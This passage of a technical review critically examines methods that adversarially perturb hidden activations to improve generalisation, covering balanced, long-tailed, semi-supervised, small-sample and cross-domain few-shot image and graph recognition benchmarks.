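$$\sum_{c\in P}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\;\max_{\|\delta_c\|\le\varepsilon_c}L\big(f(h_i+\delta_c),c\big)\;+\;\sum_{c\in N}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\;\min_{\|\delta_c\|\le\varepsilon_c}L\big(f(h_i+\delta_c),c\big)$$

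P contains the classes to strengthen, which are the rare classes on long-tailed data and the classes with below-average accuracy on balanced data. N contains the other classes. The perturbation raises the loss for classes in P and lowers it for classes in N. Each class c has its own budget ε_c, which grows as the class's accuracy, or a similar statistic, gets further from a threshold.

On the balanced datasets, Li reports these error rates:

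| Training | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.89% | 5.91% | 18.85% | 24.56% |
| Dropout | 3.52% | 5.65% | 18.12% | 23.85% |
| Manifold Mixup | 3.38% | 5.35% | 17.65% | 23.28% |
| Learned logit perturbation | 3.28% | 5.12% | 17.08% | 22.65% |
| LPA | 3.06% | 4.82% | 16.48% | 21.92% |

LPA beat Manifold Mixup by 0.3 to 1.4 points. But perturbing only the logits achieved nearly three-quarters of LPA's gain in every column, so the hidden layer contributed the smaller part. Li's 16.48% error on CIFAR-100 needs checking, because Li reports it for a 28-layer wide network in one table and for a much smaller 16-layer network in another.

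On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance of 100 to 1, Li reports an accuracy of 34.2% for LPA, 5.4 points above logit perturbation, with the largest improvement on the rare classes. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) reported about 38% for ordinary training of the same kind of network, a ResNet-32, at the same imbalance, and about 42% for its own method. Since LPA did worse than ordinary training had done seven years earlier, the methods it beat must have run under poor conditions, and the result is weak evidence on whether hidden perturbation helps rare classes.

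According to Li, an LPA perturbation that lengthens a class's activations creates more diverse examples and strengthens the class, while one that shortens them weakens it. This does not follow from the objective, which controls the loss, not the length. In the running example, with h = (2, 1), w = (1, −1) and label +1, the loss-raising perturbation moves h to (1.646, 1.354) and shortens it from 2.236 to 2.131. Lengthening h by 10% without changing its direction would raise the score to 1.1 and lower the loss from 0.313 to 0.287. For a single linear unit without a bias, the loss-raising step shortens the activation of every correctly classified example unless the step is more than twice the distance to the decision boundary. Li's measurements don't show whether the explanation is right, because they compare the size of the perturbation with the size of the activation, not the activation's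 length before and after the perturbation.

The results by layer raise another doubt. On ResNet-110, Li got the lowest error by perturbing the output of the third stage. Perturbing the first stage gave a higher error, and perturbing the logits gave the same error as logit perturbation. In the standard ResNet-110 for CIFAR, only average pooling and a linear layer follow the third stage. Both are linear, so adding one fixed vector to all the activations of a class adds one fixed vector to their logits. Logit perturbation could therefore produce the same effect as LPA at that layer, apart from the shape of the budget. Li's network may differ from the standard one, since the paper counts two further stages after the third.

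One step in a faster variant of LPA is not well defined. The variant averages the loss gradients of a class, applies a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ordered by size, and keeps the largest quarter of them. But the average of several gradient vectors is a single vector, which has only one component. In the running example, the gradient (−0.269, 0.269) has one singular value, 0.380, so there is nothing to discard. If Li instead decomposed the matrix of all the individual gradients, the components would have arbitrary signs, so adding them up could lower the loss as easily as raise it. Li nevertheless reports that the variant cuts the extra training time from 18% to 12% with almost the same accuracy.

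The loss-lowering half of the objective is also hard to reconcile with earlier results. Test accuracy collapsed when You and colleagues trained with loss-lowering perturbations, possibly because the network learned to infer the label from the perturbations. LPA adds the same vector to every image of a class, which should make the label even easier to infer. Perhaps small budgets prevent this. On CIFAR-100-LT, Li found stable results for budgets between 0.05 and 0.3 and worse results above 0.5.

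Li's third set of tests also limits variety, by training on some styles of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, and testing on a style absent from training. With a network already trained on ImageNet, LPA raised accuracy by 1.8 to 3.0 points over ordinary training on four benchmarks, and by 0.6 to 0.8 points over the best competing method. These figures are averages of three runs.

### Few labels but plentiful inputs

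Labelled examples are often scarcer than unlabelled ones. A network can then learn the general structure of its inputs from the unlabelled examples and needs labels only to match that structure to classes.

Jin and Zhang (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks*, worked with citation graphs, in which each node is a scientific paper, each link a citation, and the task is to predict a paper's topic. A graph convolution network computes each node's activation from its own features and those of its neighbours. Their method, LAT-GCN, perturbs the output H of the first of two layers and penalises the resulting change in the network's output:

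$$R=\max_{\|\zeta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\big\lVert \tilde A(H+\zeta)W-\tilde A H W\big\rVert^2=\max_{\|\zeta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\big\lVert \tilde A\,\zeta\,W\big\rVert^2$$

Here ζᵢ is the perturbation of node i, Ã encodes the links and W holds the weights of the second layer. The activation H cancels out because the second layer is linear. The penalty therefore depends only on the graph and W, not on the labels or activations. Doubling W quadruples the penalty, so LAT-GCN in effect applies a form of weight decay, shaped by the graph, to the second layer. Training can also reduce the penalty by making H larger and W smaller.

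Over 20 random splits, LAT-GCN raised accuracy over ordinary training from 70.9% to 72.1% on the Citeseer graph and from 81.4% to 82.3% on Cora, but lowered it from 79.0% to 78.8% on Pubmed. A simplified graph network with no adversary reached 71.9% on Citeseer. Jin and Zhang also varied the share of Cora used for training from 10% to 80%, and found LAT-GCN better than or about equal to ordinary training at every share. Cora has fewer than 3,000 nodes, so the 10% setting has fewer than 300 labels. In that setting, accuracy rose with the perturbation budget up to about 0.17 and then fell.

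These experiments show a small benefit with few labels, but every test node was already in the graph during training, and training perturbed the test nodes' activations too. Jin and Zhang suggest that perturbing H keeps the examples realistic, as the perturbations of Stutz and colleagues did, but this cannot explain the gain because H drops out of the penalty. The obvious control would be ordinary weight decay on the second layer, tuned as carefully as the perturbation.

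Shinoda, Worrall and Brostow (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Ladder Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, came closer to a proper test of scarcity. They trained on MNIST with 50, 100 or 1,000 labelled digits, plus all 60,000 training digits without labels. They started with the ladder network, which adds Gaussian noise to every layer and learns to remove it. They also added virtual adversarial noise, either to the input alone or to every layer. This noise is the perturbation that most changes the network's own prediction, so computing it needs no label.

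| Training | 50 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input training, no ladder | 5.38 ± 2.92% | 2.14 ± 0.64% | 1.11 ± 0.05% |
| Ladder: random noise in every layer | 1.86 ± 0.43% | 1.45 ± 0.36% | 1.10 ± 0.05% |
| Ladder plus adversarial noise in the input | 1.52 ± 0.20% | 1.30 ± 0.09% | 1.48 ± 0.03% |
| Ladder plus adversarial noise in every layer | 1.42 ± 0.12% | 1.25 ± 0.06% | 1.51 ± 0.06% |

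Adversarial noise in every layer lowered the error by 0.44 points with 50 labels and by 0.20 with 100, but raised it by 0.41 with 1,000. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the extra regularisation helps only when the task is hard enough.

Most of that benefit came from perturbing the input, however. Perturbing the hidden layers as well reduced the error by only 0.10 points with 50 labels and 0.05 with 100, which is within the variation between runs. With 100 labels, the perturbation budget was 0.48 for the first layer but 0.0014 for the layers from the second upwards, so the upper layers were hardly perturbed.

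The reversal at 1,000 labels may be due to the size of the perturbation budget instead of the number of labels. In the version that perturbs only the input, the budget was 0.07 with 50 or 100 labels and 2.52 with 1,000. Shinoda and colleagues describe their tuning as very rough. With a smaller budget at 1,000 labels, the benefit might have shrunk to zero instead of becoming a harm.

Labels are also scarce in segmentation, because someone has to draw the outlines by hand. *Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Consistency Training* (2020) describes a way to perturb the encoder's output for unlabelled images: draw a little random noise, compute the gradient of the resulting change in the prediction, and rescale that gradient to length ε. The network is then trained to make the same prediction with and without this perturbation. *Perturbed and Strict Mean Teachers for Semi-supervised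 Semantic Segmentation* (2021) reports that adding this kind of adversarial feature perturbation to random perturbations of the network, features and images further improved generalisation on Pascal VOC 2012 and Cityscapes.

Medical imaging would be a natural application, since labelled scans are expensive and privacy rules restrict sharing, but the closest studies use other kinds of perturbation. *Cooperative Training and Latent Space Data Augmentation for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2021) masks parts of the hidden code of a heart scan and decodes the rest into corrupted images and faulty outlines for further training. This masking resembles dropout more than a bounded adversarial shift. Even with 70 training subjects, a large set for that study, the method improved accuracy over standard training, both on similar scans and on scans with different characteristics. *Enhancing MR Image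 Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) does use an adversary, for heart and prostate scans with limited labels, but it changes the brightness and shape of the image itself, which guarantees plausible scans in a way that perturbing activations does not.

### Small training sets and a generator's code

The largest gains on small image sets come from Yüksel and colleagues. They first trained a normalising flow, which encodes and decodes images exactly. During classifier training, an adversary shifted each image's code in the direction that most raised the classifier's loss, and the flow decoded the result into a new training image. This image passed through all the classifier's layers, as in other data augmentation, so the adversary did not perturb the classifier's activations directly.

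The training sets were 5% of CIFAR-10 (2,500 images), 10% of CIFAR-100 and 5% of SVHN. The experiments also included random shifts of the hidden activations, so readers can work out how much of the gain depended on the shifts being adversarial.

| Training set and classifier or flow | Ordinary | Random shift | Adversarial shift | Share of gain from random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 64.1% | 70.1% | 80.4% | 37% |
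| The same, without augmentation | 49.8% | 54.9% | 58.2% | 61% |
| 5% of CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 65.6% | 72.7% | 77.1% | 62% |
| 10% of CIFAR-100, flow from CIFAR-10 | 36.4% | 42.3% | 45.0% | 69% |
| 5% of SVHN, flow from SVHN | 81.2% | 84.9% | 86.9% | 65% |
| 5% of SVHN, flow from CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 90.0% | 90.5% | 95% |
| All of CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 79% |

Yüksel and colleagues report relative accuracy gains of 10% to 25% on small training sets. The 25% gain is a rise from 64.1% to 80.4%. With all the images, the same method gained only 1.4 points. The advantage of adversarial over random shifts also shrank, from 10.3 points on 5% of CIFAR-10 to 0.3 points on the whole dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, they trained on 600, 2,400, 6,000 and 50,000 images, with three runs at each size. Adversarial shifts helped at every size and most at the smallest, while random shifts did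 about as well as ordinary training.

These comparisons treat random noise more fairly than most. On SVHN, the random shifts had a length of 15, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for the adversarial ones, so the noise was strong enough to matter. Random noise produced more than half of the gain in most rows, and nearly all of it with the flow trained on CIFAR-10. Replacing a flow trained on SVHN with the CIFAR-10 one helped more than adding the adversary did.

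The effect of augmentation contradicts Wei and Ma's pattern. The adversarial shift gained 16.3 points with crops and mirror images but only 8.4 without them, when it reached 58.2%, below the 64.1% from crops and mirror images alone. One explanation is that a flow trained on augmented images learns to produce further crops and reflections, which gives the adversary a wider range of realistic changes. AMO has no generator, so it cannot gain from augmentation in this way.

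The training data may also be less scarce than the subset sizes suggest. On Fashion-MNIST, the flow was trained on the full dataset even when the classifier was trained on only 600 images. If the flow for the CIFAR-10 test was likewise trained on all 50,000 images, then labels were scarce in that test too, but images were not. Yüksel and colleagues also used one fixed subset for all methods, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how much the result depends on the subset. Mixup, which needs no generative model, reached 73.4% on that subset.

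The benefit seems to come from how realistic the altered images are, rather than how much they were changed. The adversarial shifts of the code changed each image about four times as much as a typical input-space PGD attack, but the resulting images were statistically much closer to real CIFAR-10 images. Training on PGD-altered images instead lowered accuracy on the full dataset from 95.2% to 86.3%. Perturbations of hidden activations are not decoded into images, so with 2,500 training images they could either help, as the code shifts did, or lower accuracy, as PGD did.

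### How adversarial training can hurt on small samples

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, showed that adversarial training can do more harm when there are fewer examples. They studied attacks on the input that remove information about the class without changing the class, such as covering part of an object or darkening it. On small samples, training against such an attack made networks worse at resisting the same attack.

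The proof uses a simple model in which each input has d numbers. The first is +r/2 or −r/2 depending on the label, and the others are Gaussian noise. The adversary may move the first number by up to ε towards the wrong class. There are fewer training examples than dimensions, and the classifier is the linear one with the widest margin, which is what long training converges to.

Adversarial training then amounts to ordinary training on examples shifted towards the decision boundary. In many dimensions, a few random examples are far apart, so a classifier can separate them by their noise alone. Shifting the examples makes the informative number look weaker while the noise remains as useful as before. The classifier's weight on the informative number is proportional to r − 2ε, and its weight on the noise is roughly proportional to 2√((d − 1)/n), where n is the number of examples. With noise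 of standard deviation 1, the error on unaltered data is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{\tfrac r2\left(\tfrac r2-\varepsilon\right)}{\sqrt{(d-1)/n}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For d = 10,000, r = 12 and ε = 4.5, the formula gives the following clean errors:

| Training examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
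| 5 | 21% | 42% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 26% |
| 500 | about 0% | 2% |

Adversarial training does the most harm when the training set is moderate in size. With 500 examples both classifiers find the informative number, and with five neither does so reliably. Clarysse and colleagues prove that in this model the error rises steadily with the perturbation size ε, on both clean and attacked test data.

Their image experiments follow the same pattern. They pasted water birds and land birds onto varied backgrounds and trained a network pretrained on ImageNet, with an adversary that could darken or brighten the bird. Adversarial training raised the error under attack when there were fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it when there were more. With 20 images, the network changed its answers slightly less often under attack, but it made so many more mistakes on unaltered images that the total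 error rose. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, training against black squares of 2 × 2 pixels did similar harm, and a more exact search for the worst square increased the harm. On the bird images, stopping training early did not remove the effect.

The proof carries over to hidden layers only for some perturbation budgets. Consider a network whose lower part is fixed and whose upper part is linear and takes the last hidden layer's activations h as input, where h has one informative unit and many noisy ones. An adversary with a Euclidean budget of ε reduces every example's margin by ε times the length of the weight vector. Margins are measured with weight vectors of length 1, so every candidate classifier loses ε and the widest-margin classifier stays the same. Training therefore converges to the same classifier with or without the adversary, as long as ε is smaller than the margin.

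An adversary that can change each entry by up to ε can reduce a linear classifier's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is large when the weights are spread over thousands of noisy units, so training against this adversary pushes the classifier towards the one informative unit and should help. If the information is spread over many units and the noise is in a few, the same budget does harm. The damage that Clarysse and colleagues prove requires an adversary that concentrates on the informative direction, but most hidden-layer methods use Euclidean or per-entry budgets.

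The effect also depends on whether the lower part of the network is trained. A network that has learned well keeps mainly the variation that separates the classes, so almost any adversarial perturbation of its hidden layers will affect the informative directions. But those layers also contain little noise that the classifier could use instead. The harm therefore seems most likely when a network trains from scratch on a small set and has not yet discarded the noise. None of the experiments above tested this with hidden perturbations.

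### The missing learning curve

None of these studies varies only the number of training examples while comparing four kinds of training: ordinary, with random hidden noise, with adversarial hidden perturbation and with adversarial input perturbation. Shinoda and colleagues came closest, but they also used 60,000 unlabelled images and changed the budget with the number of labels. *Concave Certificates* (2026) trained on 1,000 MNIST images with ten runs for each budget, but it covers only input perturbation at one training-set size, and it reports the gap between training and test accuracy, which an adversary can narrow simply by lowering training accuracy.

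CIFAR-10 would be a suitable dataset, with 10, 50, 250, 1,000 and 5,000 images per class. Five random draws at each size and five settings for each kind of training would take 500 runs. Several details would decide whether the result is trustworthy:

- Each kind of training needs its own tuned strength, and ordinary training needs a tuned learning rate and weight decay.
- The validation images for this tuning have to come out of the small training set. A large validation set would bring in labels that a real user would not have.
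- The hidden budget should scale with the activations.
- All runs should make the same number of weight updates and report the accuracy at the end, not at the best epoch.
- Every condition should run with and without augmentation, since Wei and Ma's gain grew without it and Yüksel and colleagues' gain shrank.

A useful plot would show the lead of adversarial hidden perturbation over tuned random noise at each training-set size. If the lead grows steadily as the images become fewer, the perturbation is making up for missing data. If it peaks at a few hundred images per class and disappears at ten, the network is probably memorising tiny sets despite the perturbation, as Srivastava and colleagues proposed for dropout. A lead close to zero at every size would mean that random noise, which takes less compute, is enough.

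## Results in few-shot image recognition

Adversarially perturbing hidden activations usually raises accuracy in few-shot image recognition. But nearly all of these studies apply the perturbation while the network trains on tens of thousands of images of other classes, so their results mainly measure how well features transfer to new classes.

### The few-shot protocol

An N-way K-shot test draws N new classes and K labelled images of each, which form the support set. The network must then assign further images, called query images, to the right classes. In a 5-way 1-shot test it gets five labelled images in all, and guessing gives 20% accuracy. Researchers average accuracy across a thousand or more randomly drawn tasks. The margins of error they publish, mostly under one percentage point, reflect the variation between tasks but not how much the result would change if the network were trained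 again.

The usual dataset is miniImageNet, which has 600 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. Of these classes, 64 are used for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. The network first trains on the 38,400 images of the training classes, either by ordinary classification or on many artificial few-shot tasks (meta-learning). Data is scarce only in the second stage, when the network is given the test classes. A common method then averages the hidden activations of each class's support images into a prototype, without further training, and assigns each query image to the class with the nearest prototype.

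Perturbation in the first stage could help here by reducing the spread of activations within each class. If these activations have variance s² in some irrelevant direction, a prototype averaged from K images has an error variance of s²/K in that direction. Halving s² reduces this error variance as much as doubling the number of labelled images, and the reduction is largest when K is 1.

### Reweighting the regions of an image

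Shen, Shi and Sun (2019), in *Learning from Adversarial Features for Few-Shot Classification*, used ordinary classification for the first stage and perturbed the pooling step. Their feature map X has 512 channels, each an 8 × 8 grid. Global average pooling replaces each grid by its mean, which amounts to weighting the 64 positions with a mask whose entries are all 1/64. Each training step works as follows:

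1. Pool X with the uniform mask and classify the result.
2. Compute the entropy of the prediction, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability given to class i. Entropy is high when the network is uncertain.
3. Take the gradient of the entropy with respect to the mask, and add 0.2 times this gradient to the mask.
4. Pool X with the new mask and update the weights to lower the classification loss on the result.

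Suppose a dog picture has only two positions, the head and the body, and a two-class network scores them 4 and 1 for the correct class. With weights of 0.5 each, the pooled score is 2.5. The adversarial step lowers the head's weight to 0.36 and the body's to 0.46, which reduces the pooled score to 1.90. Because the head's weight falls more, there is more pressure during training to learn from the body.

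The perturbed activation is a weighted sum of activations from the image's own regions. This only partly answers the objection that a perturbed activation may correspond to no image, because the mask weights can become negative. Rescaling the activations does not change the relative size of the perturbation. The classifier compares directions using cosine similarity, so multiplying the activations X by ten leaves the gradient for the mask unchanged, and the perturbation also grows tenfold.

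Shen and colleagues chose entropy because the gradient of the ordinary loss becomes very small once the network is confident. The entropy gradient also shrinks, but more slowly. For a two-class prediction with 99% confidence, it is about 4.5 times as large as the ordinary loss gradient. Their scaling of the cosine probably matters more. They multiply it by 20 for the training loss but only by 5 when computing the mask. With a cosine of 1 to the correct class and 0 to the other 63, a factor of 5 limits confidence to 70%.

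The full method also includes what they call multi-scale learning, in which extra layers condense the feature map into one more vector that the same classifier must also label. At test time they remove the extra layers and the adversarial mask. They tested each part separately on miniImageNet and the larger tieredImageNet.

| First-stage training | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | tieredImageNet, 1-shot | tieredImageNet, 5-shot |
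|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.24% | 74.05% | 66.21% | 81.33% |
| Adversarial mask | 61.56% | 76.97% | 68.90% | 82.24% |
| Multi-scale | 58.02% | 74.32% | 67.75% | 82.57% |
| Both | 63.28% | 78.70% | 69.54% | 84.35% |

On miniImageNet, the mask alone added 3.3 points with one label per class and 2.9 with five, while multi-scale learning alone changed almost nothing. On tieredImageNet, the mask alone added 2.7 points with one label and 0.9 with five, and multi-scale learning alone added 1.5 and 1.2. Going from one label to five raised ordinary accuracy on miniImageNet by 15.8 points, about five times the mask's 1-shot gain.

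No run used a randomly altered mask, which would resemble dropout applied to image regions. Without that comparison, the gain could come from varying the pooling weights in any direction, not just the adversarial one.

### Whether smaller datasets gain more

Shen and colleagues argue that overfitting is worse on less diverse data, so the method should help more on miniImageNet, with its 64 training classes, than on tieredImageNet, with 351. They cite the full method's gains of 5.0 and 4.7 points on miniImageNet and 3.3 and 3.0 points on tieredImageNet.

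Those figures combine the effects of the mask and multi-scale learning, and multi-scale learning alone helped more on the larger dataset. Adding the mask to multi-scale learning gained 5.3 and 4.4 points on miniImageNet but only 1.8 and 1.8 on tieredImageNet, which supports the claim more strongly than the paper's own comparison. The results for the mask alone support it less, since the mask removed 8.0% of the errors on both datasets in the 1-shot test.

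The datasets differ both in size and in how their classes are split. According to *Meta-Learning with Latent Embedding Optimization* (2018), tieredImageNet has 779,165 images in 608 classes and separates training from test classes by broad category, whereas miniImageNet's classes are a random selection. tieredImageNet has about 1,280 images per class, compared with 600 in miniImageNet, and roughly 450,000 training images, compared with 38,400. Its test classes should also be less similar to its training classes, though how much less varies. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018), which introduced tieredImageNet, describes "working dog" as fairly similar to the training categories and "geological formation" as quite different.

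The number of classes, the number of images per class and the distance to the test classes all differ between the two datasets. Training on 64 random classes from tieredImageNet and testing on its usual test classes would isolate the effect of the number of classes. Training on fewer images per class would isolate the effect of the number of images. Until someone runs these experiments, the claim is plausible but rests on two datasets.

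Scarcity in the second stage is easier to study, because only the number of labels changes between the 1-shot and 5-shot tests. The mask raised accuracy by more points with one label per class than with five in three of the four comparisons, and by the same amount in the fourth. But it removed a larger share of the errors with five labels in three of the four. Whether the mask helps more when labels are scarcer therefore depends on the measure, as it did with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

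### Perturbing style statistics

In cross-domain few-shot recognition, the test images differ from the training images in type as well as class. Networks typically train on miniImageNet and are then tested on eight other datasets: ChestX (chest X-rays), ISIC (skin lesions), EuroSAT (satellite pictures), CropDisease (diseased leaves), CUB (birds), Cars, Places (scenes) and Plantae (plants). Several methods for this task perturb only the style statistics, which are the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel over all positions in the feature map. These statistics carry much of an image's colour, contrast and texture.

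Fu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *StyleAdv*, apply FGSM to them:

$$\mu_{\text{adv}}=\mu+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\mu L),\qquad \sigma_{\text{adv}}=\sigma+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\sigma L)$$

They then standardise the feature map and give it the new mean and standard deviation, in the same way as Chen and colleagues' A-FAN.

If a channel has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 at four positions, its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2.24. Raising the mean by 0.8 and lowering the standard deviation by 0.8 gives 2.87, 4.16, 5.44 and 6.73. The level and contrast change, but the spatial pattern stays the same. The adversary controls only the mean and standard deviation of each channel, so on a feature map the size of Shen and colleagues' it could set 1,024 numbers instead of 32,768. This restriction makes the adversary less likely to destroy the information that identifies the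 object.

### Learning to produce unfamiliar features

*Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (Hu and Ma, 2022) also changes channel statistics, but trains its adversary with a discriminator instead of the classification loss. After each batch normalisation layer, the method (AFA) multiplies every channel by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. The discriminator, a small additional classifier, learns to tell the altered features from the originals. The factors and offsets are trained to make the two easy to distinguish, while the rest of the network is trained to make them indistinguishable and to classify the altered features correctly. A further term rewards changes in the correlations between channels.

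With a matching network, an early few-shot method that compares query images with support images, AFA changed accuracy as follows:

| Target dataset | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX | 22.3% → 22.1% | 22.9% → 23.2% |
| ISIC | 29.6% → 32.3% | 33.0% → 39.9% |
| EuroSAT | 54.2% → 61.3% | 67.5% → 69.6% |
| CropDisease | 57.6% → 60.7% | 73.3% → 80.1% |
| CUB | 35.9% → 41.0% | 51.4% → 59.5% |
| Cars | 30.8% → 33.5% | 39.0% → 46.1% |
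| Places | 49.9% → 54.7% | 63.2% → 68.9% |
| Plantae | 32.7% → 37.6% | 46.5% → 52.4% |

The average gain was 3.8 points in the 1-shot setting and 5.4 in the 5-shot setting. Accuracy on ChestX hardly changed and was close to the 20% expected from guessing in every case. With a different few-shot classifier, AFA lowered 1-shot accuracy on ISIC from 35.1% to 34.3%.

Hu and Ma also compared AFA with an earlier method that draws the factors and offsets at random with a fixed strength. They tested both methods on a graph neural network (GNN), which classifies query images by passing information between them and the support images. On CUB, Cars, Places and Plantae, the random version raised 1-shot accuracy by an average of 0.4 points and AFA by 2.4. In the 5-shot test, the gains were 1.4 and 5.5 points. The fixed strength came from settings chosen by hand, so a tuned random version might do better.

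### StyleAdv and its controls

StyleAdv perturbs the first three blocks of the network in turn, each time starting from features changed by the earlier perturbations. It draws ε at random from 0.8, 0.08 and 0.008, and sometimes skips the perturbation. The network trains on clean and perturbed few-shot tasks, with a penalty when its predictions on the two differ. It is also trained to classify each image among all 64 training classes, and the adversary uses the gradient of that classification loss.

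The table gives 1-shot accuracy with a small residual network (ResNet-10) and the GNN classifier. The last column is for SRasP (Li, Fang and Xue, 2026), a later version of the idea.

| Target dataset | No style perturbation | Random style noise | StyleAdv | SRasP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX | 22.1% | 22.4% | 22.6% | 23.4% |
| ISIC | 32.5% | 31.5% | 34.0% | 37.9% |
| EuroSAT | 68.9% | 65.7% | 70.9% | 74.9% |
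| CropDisease | 68.9% | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.8% |
| CUB | 47.2% | 46.3% | 48.5% | 50.6% |
| Cars | 32.9% | 32.7% | 34.6% | 36.2% |
| Places | 55.9% | 55.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| Plantae | 37.7% | 37.3% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Average | 45.8% | 45.1% | 48.1% | 50.2% |

Fu and colleagues report a gain of 4.5 points over the GNN's published average of 43.6%. But their own network reached 45.8% when they removed the two loss terms that use adversarial styles. About half of the reported gain therefore comes from other parts of the set-up, such as the extra classification task. The adversarial styles and the consistency penalty together add the remaining 2.3 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.6 on ChestX to 5.2 on CropDisease.

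StyleAdv beat random style noise by 3.0 points on average, and the noise did slightly worse than no perturbation. However, the comparison used only one noise strength, a standard deviation of 0.063, whereas the adversary's largest step is 0.8. A stronger control is wave-SAN, an earlier method from the same group that swaps the styles of randomly chosen images. It averaged 47.4% in the 1-shot test and 62.1% in the 5-shot test, against 48.1% and 63.8% for StyleAdv, and beat StyleAdv on CUB in both tests. Most of the 1-shot benefit therefore seems to come from varying the style at all, with the adversarial direction adding perhaps a point.

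Fu and colleagues also tried the same adversary on targets other than style. Perturbing the image gave 47.0% in the 1-shot test and 61.1% in the 5-shot test, while perturbing every entry of the feature map gave 46.5% and 62.1%. Style was the best target in both tests. This may be weaker evidence for style than it seems, because they used the same values of ε for every target. Raising a channel's mean by ε adds ε to every position in it, and an adversary that can change each position separately can do at least as much damage. The feature-map adversary may have done worse because it was too strong.

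StyleAdv tolerates some variation in perturbation strength. Halving all three values of ε lowered the 1-shot average to 47.3%, and doubling them left it at 48.0%. A fixed ε of 4 lowered it to 38.8%, and a fixed ε of 20 lowered it to 31.3%. According to Fu and colleagues, accuracy collapses because these perturbations damage the features that determine the label. In the four-position example, lowering σ by 4 makes it negative, so the largest value in the channel becomes the smallest.

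A multi-step version in the style of PGD scored 47.0%, below the single-step version's 48.1%. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern on ImageNet, where extra steps turned an improvement into a decline.

### Unstable gradients and sharp minima

Li, Fang and Xue (2024) criticise StyleAdv's training dynamics in *SVasP*, the predecessor of SRasP. They compared gradient directions between epochs and found that with StyleAdv the similarity kept falling and fluctuated widely. Their explanation is that a gradient from one whole image is an unreliable guide to styles the network has not seen, and that training ends in a sharp minimum, which transfers badly.

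SRasP tries to steady the gradient with crops of the same image:

1. Take several random crops and keep the two with the highest classification loss. These tend to show background.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the style statistics, for the whole image and for each crop.
3. Multiply each crop's gradient by its cosine similarity to the whole-image gradient. A crop that points the opposite way gets a negative factor, which turns its gradient around.
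4. Average the crop gradients, normalise the result, and add a tenth of it to the normalised whole-image gradient.
5. Shift the means and standard deviations by the sign of this sum, as in StyleAdv.

In an ablation, this procedure alone raised average accuracy over the eight datasets from 45.6% to 46.9% in the 1-shot test and from 62.1% to 62.8% in the 5-shot test. Adding the other loss terms raised it to 50.2% and 65.8%. Those terms mainly require consistent predictions for the crops and the whole image, correct few-shot classification of the crops, and adversarial features that differ from clean ones. The steadier gradient accounts for less than a third of the gain. The pattern was similar for SVasP, which averages the gradients of random crops. Its accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.6% with the crop gradients and to 65.1% with the full method.

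Even that share is uncertain, because the crops can hardly change the perturbation. The last step uses only the signs of the combined gradient, in which the crops have a weight of one-tenth. If both gradients have the same length after normalisation and their entries are independent and normally distributed, the crops flip about 3% of the signs. The published classification loss also includes the crops, so the gain may come from training on more varied views of each image. The choice of crops also mattered little, since random crops achieved about four-fifths of the full method's gain.

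A falling gradient similarity may not be a fault either, because as a network learns to resist one change of style, a different change should become the most damaging. Li and colleagues support the claim about sharp minima with plots in which the loss surface looks flatter for SRasP than for SVasP or the baseline. But flatness is an unreliable guide to generalisation, and no experiment varies gradient stability while keeping the crops and loss terms the same.

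SRasP has the highest average accuracy of these style methods, but StyleAdv does better on some tests. In the 5-shot test on Plantae, StyleAdv reached 61.5% and SRasP 61.0%. With additional fine-tuning on one labelled image per class, StyleAdv reached 80.7% on CropDisease and SRasP 77.9%.

### Random noise in a vision transformer

Yi, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Random Registers for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, got comparable results without an adversary. They used a vision transformer, which represents each patch of an image as a vector (a token) and combines information across tokens through attention. During first-stage training they added tokens of Gaussian noise, which disturb the attention, and removed them afterwards.

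On ChestX, ISIC, EuroSAT and CropDisease, the noise tokens raised average 5-shot accuracy from 64.1% to 65.1%. Also replacing clusters of similar patches with noise raised it to 66.8%. In the same comparison, StyleAdv reached 64.5%. The type of noise mattered, since blanking out random patches lowered accuracy to 60.9%.

SRasP and this random-noise method score about the same on those four datasets when both use the same kind of transformer. SRasP averaged 55.0% in the 1-shot test and 66.1% in the 5-shot test, while the noise method averaged 54.9% and 66.8%. On CUB, Cars, Places and Plantae, SRasP scored about two points higher in both tests. Well-designed random noise can therefore match adversarial perturbation on medical, satellite and crop images, but not on photographs more like those in the training set.

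### Domain shift or scarcity

Style perturbation is well suited to domain shift because a new domain often differs in the statistics that the adversary changes. A network that has learned to ignore contrast and colour on miniImageNet can recognise shapes in pictures taken under other conditions. A shortage of labelled examples is a different problem, because a single picture of a bird may show an unusual pose or hide the wing pattern that distinguishes the species, and changing a channel's mean and standard deviation cannot supply the missing view.

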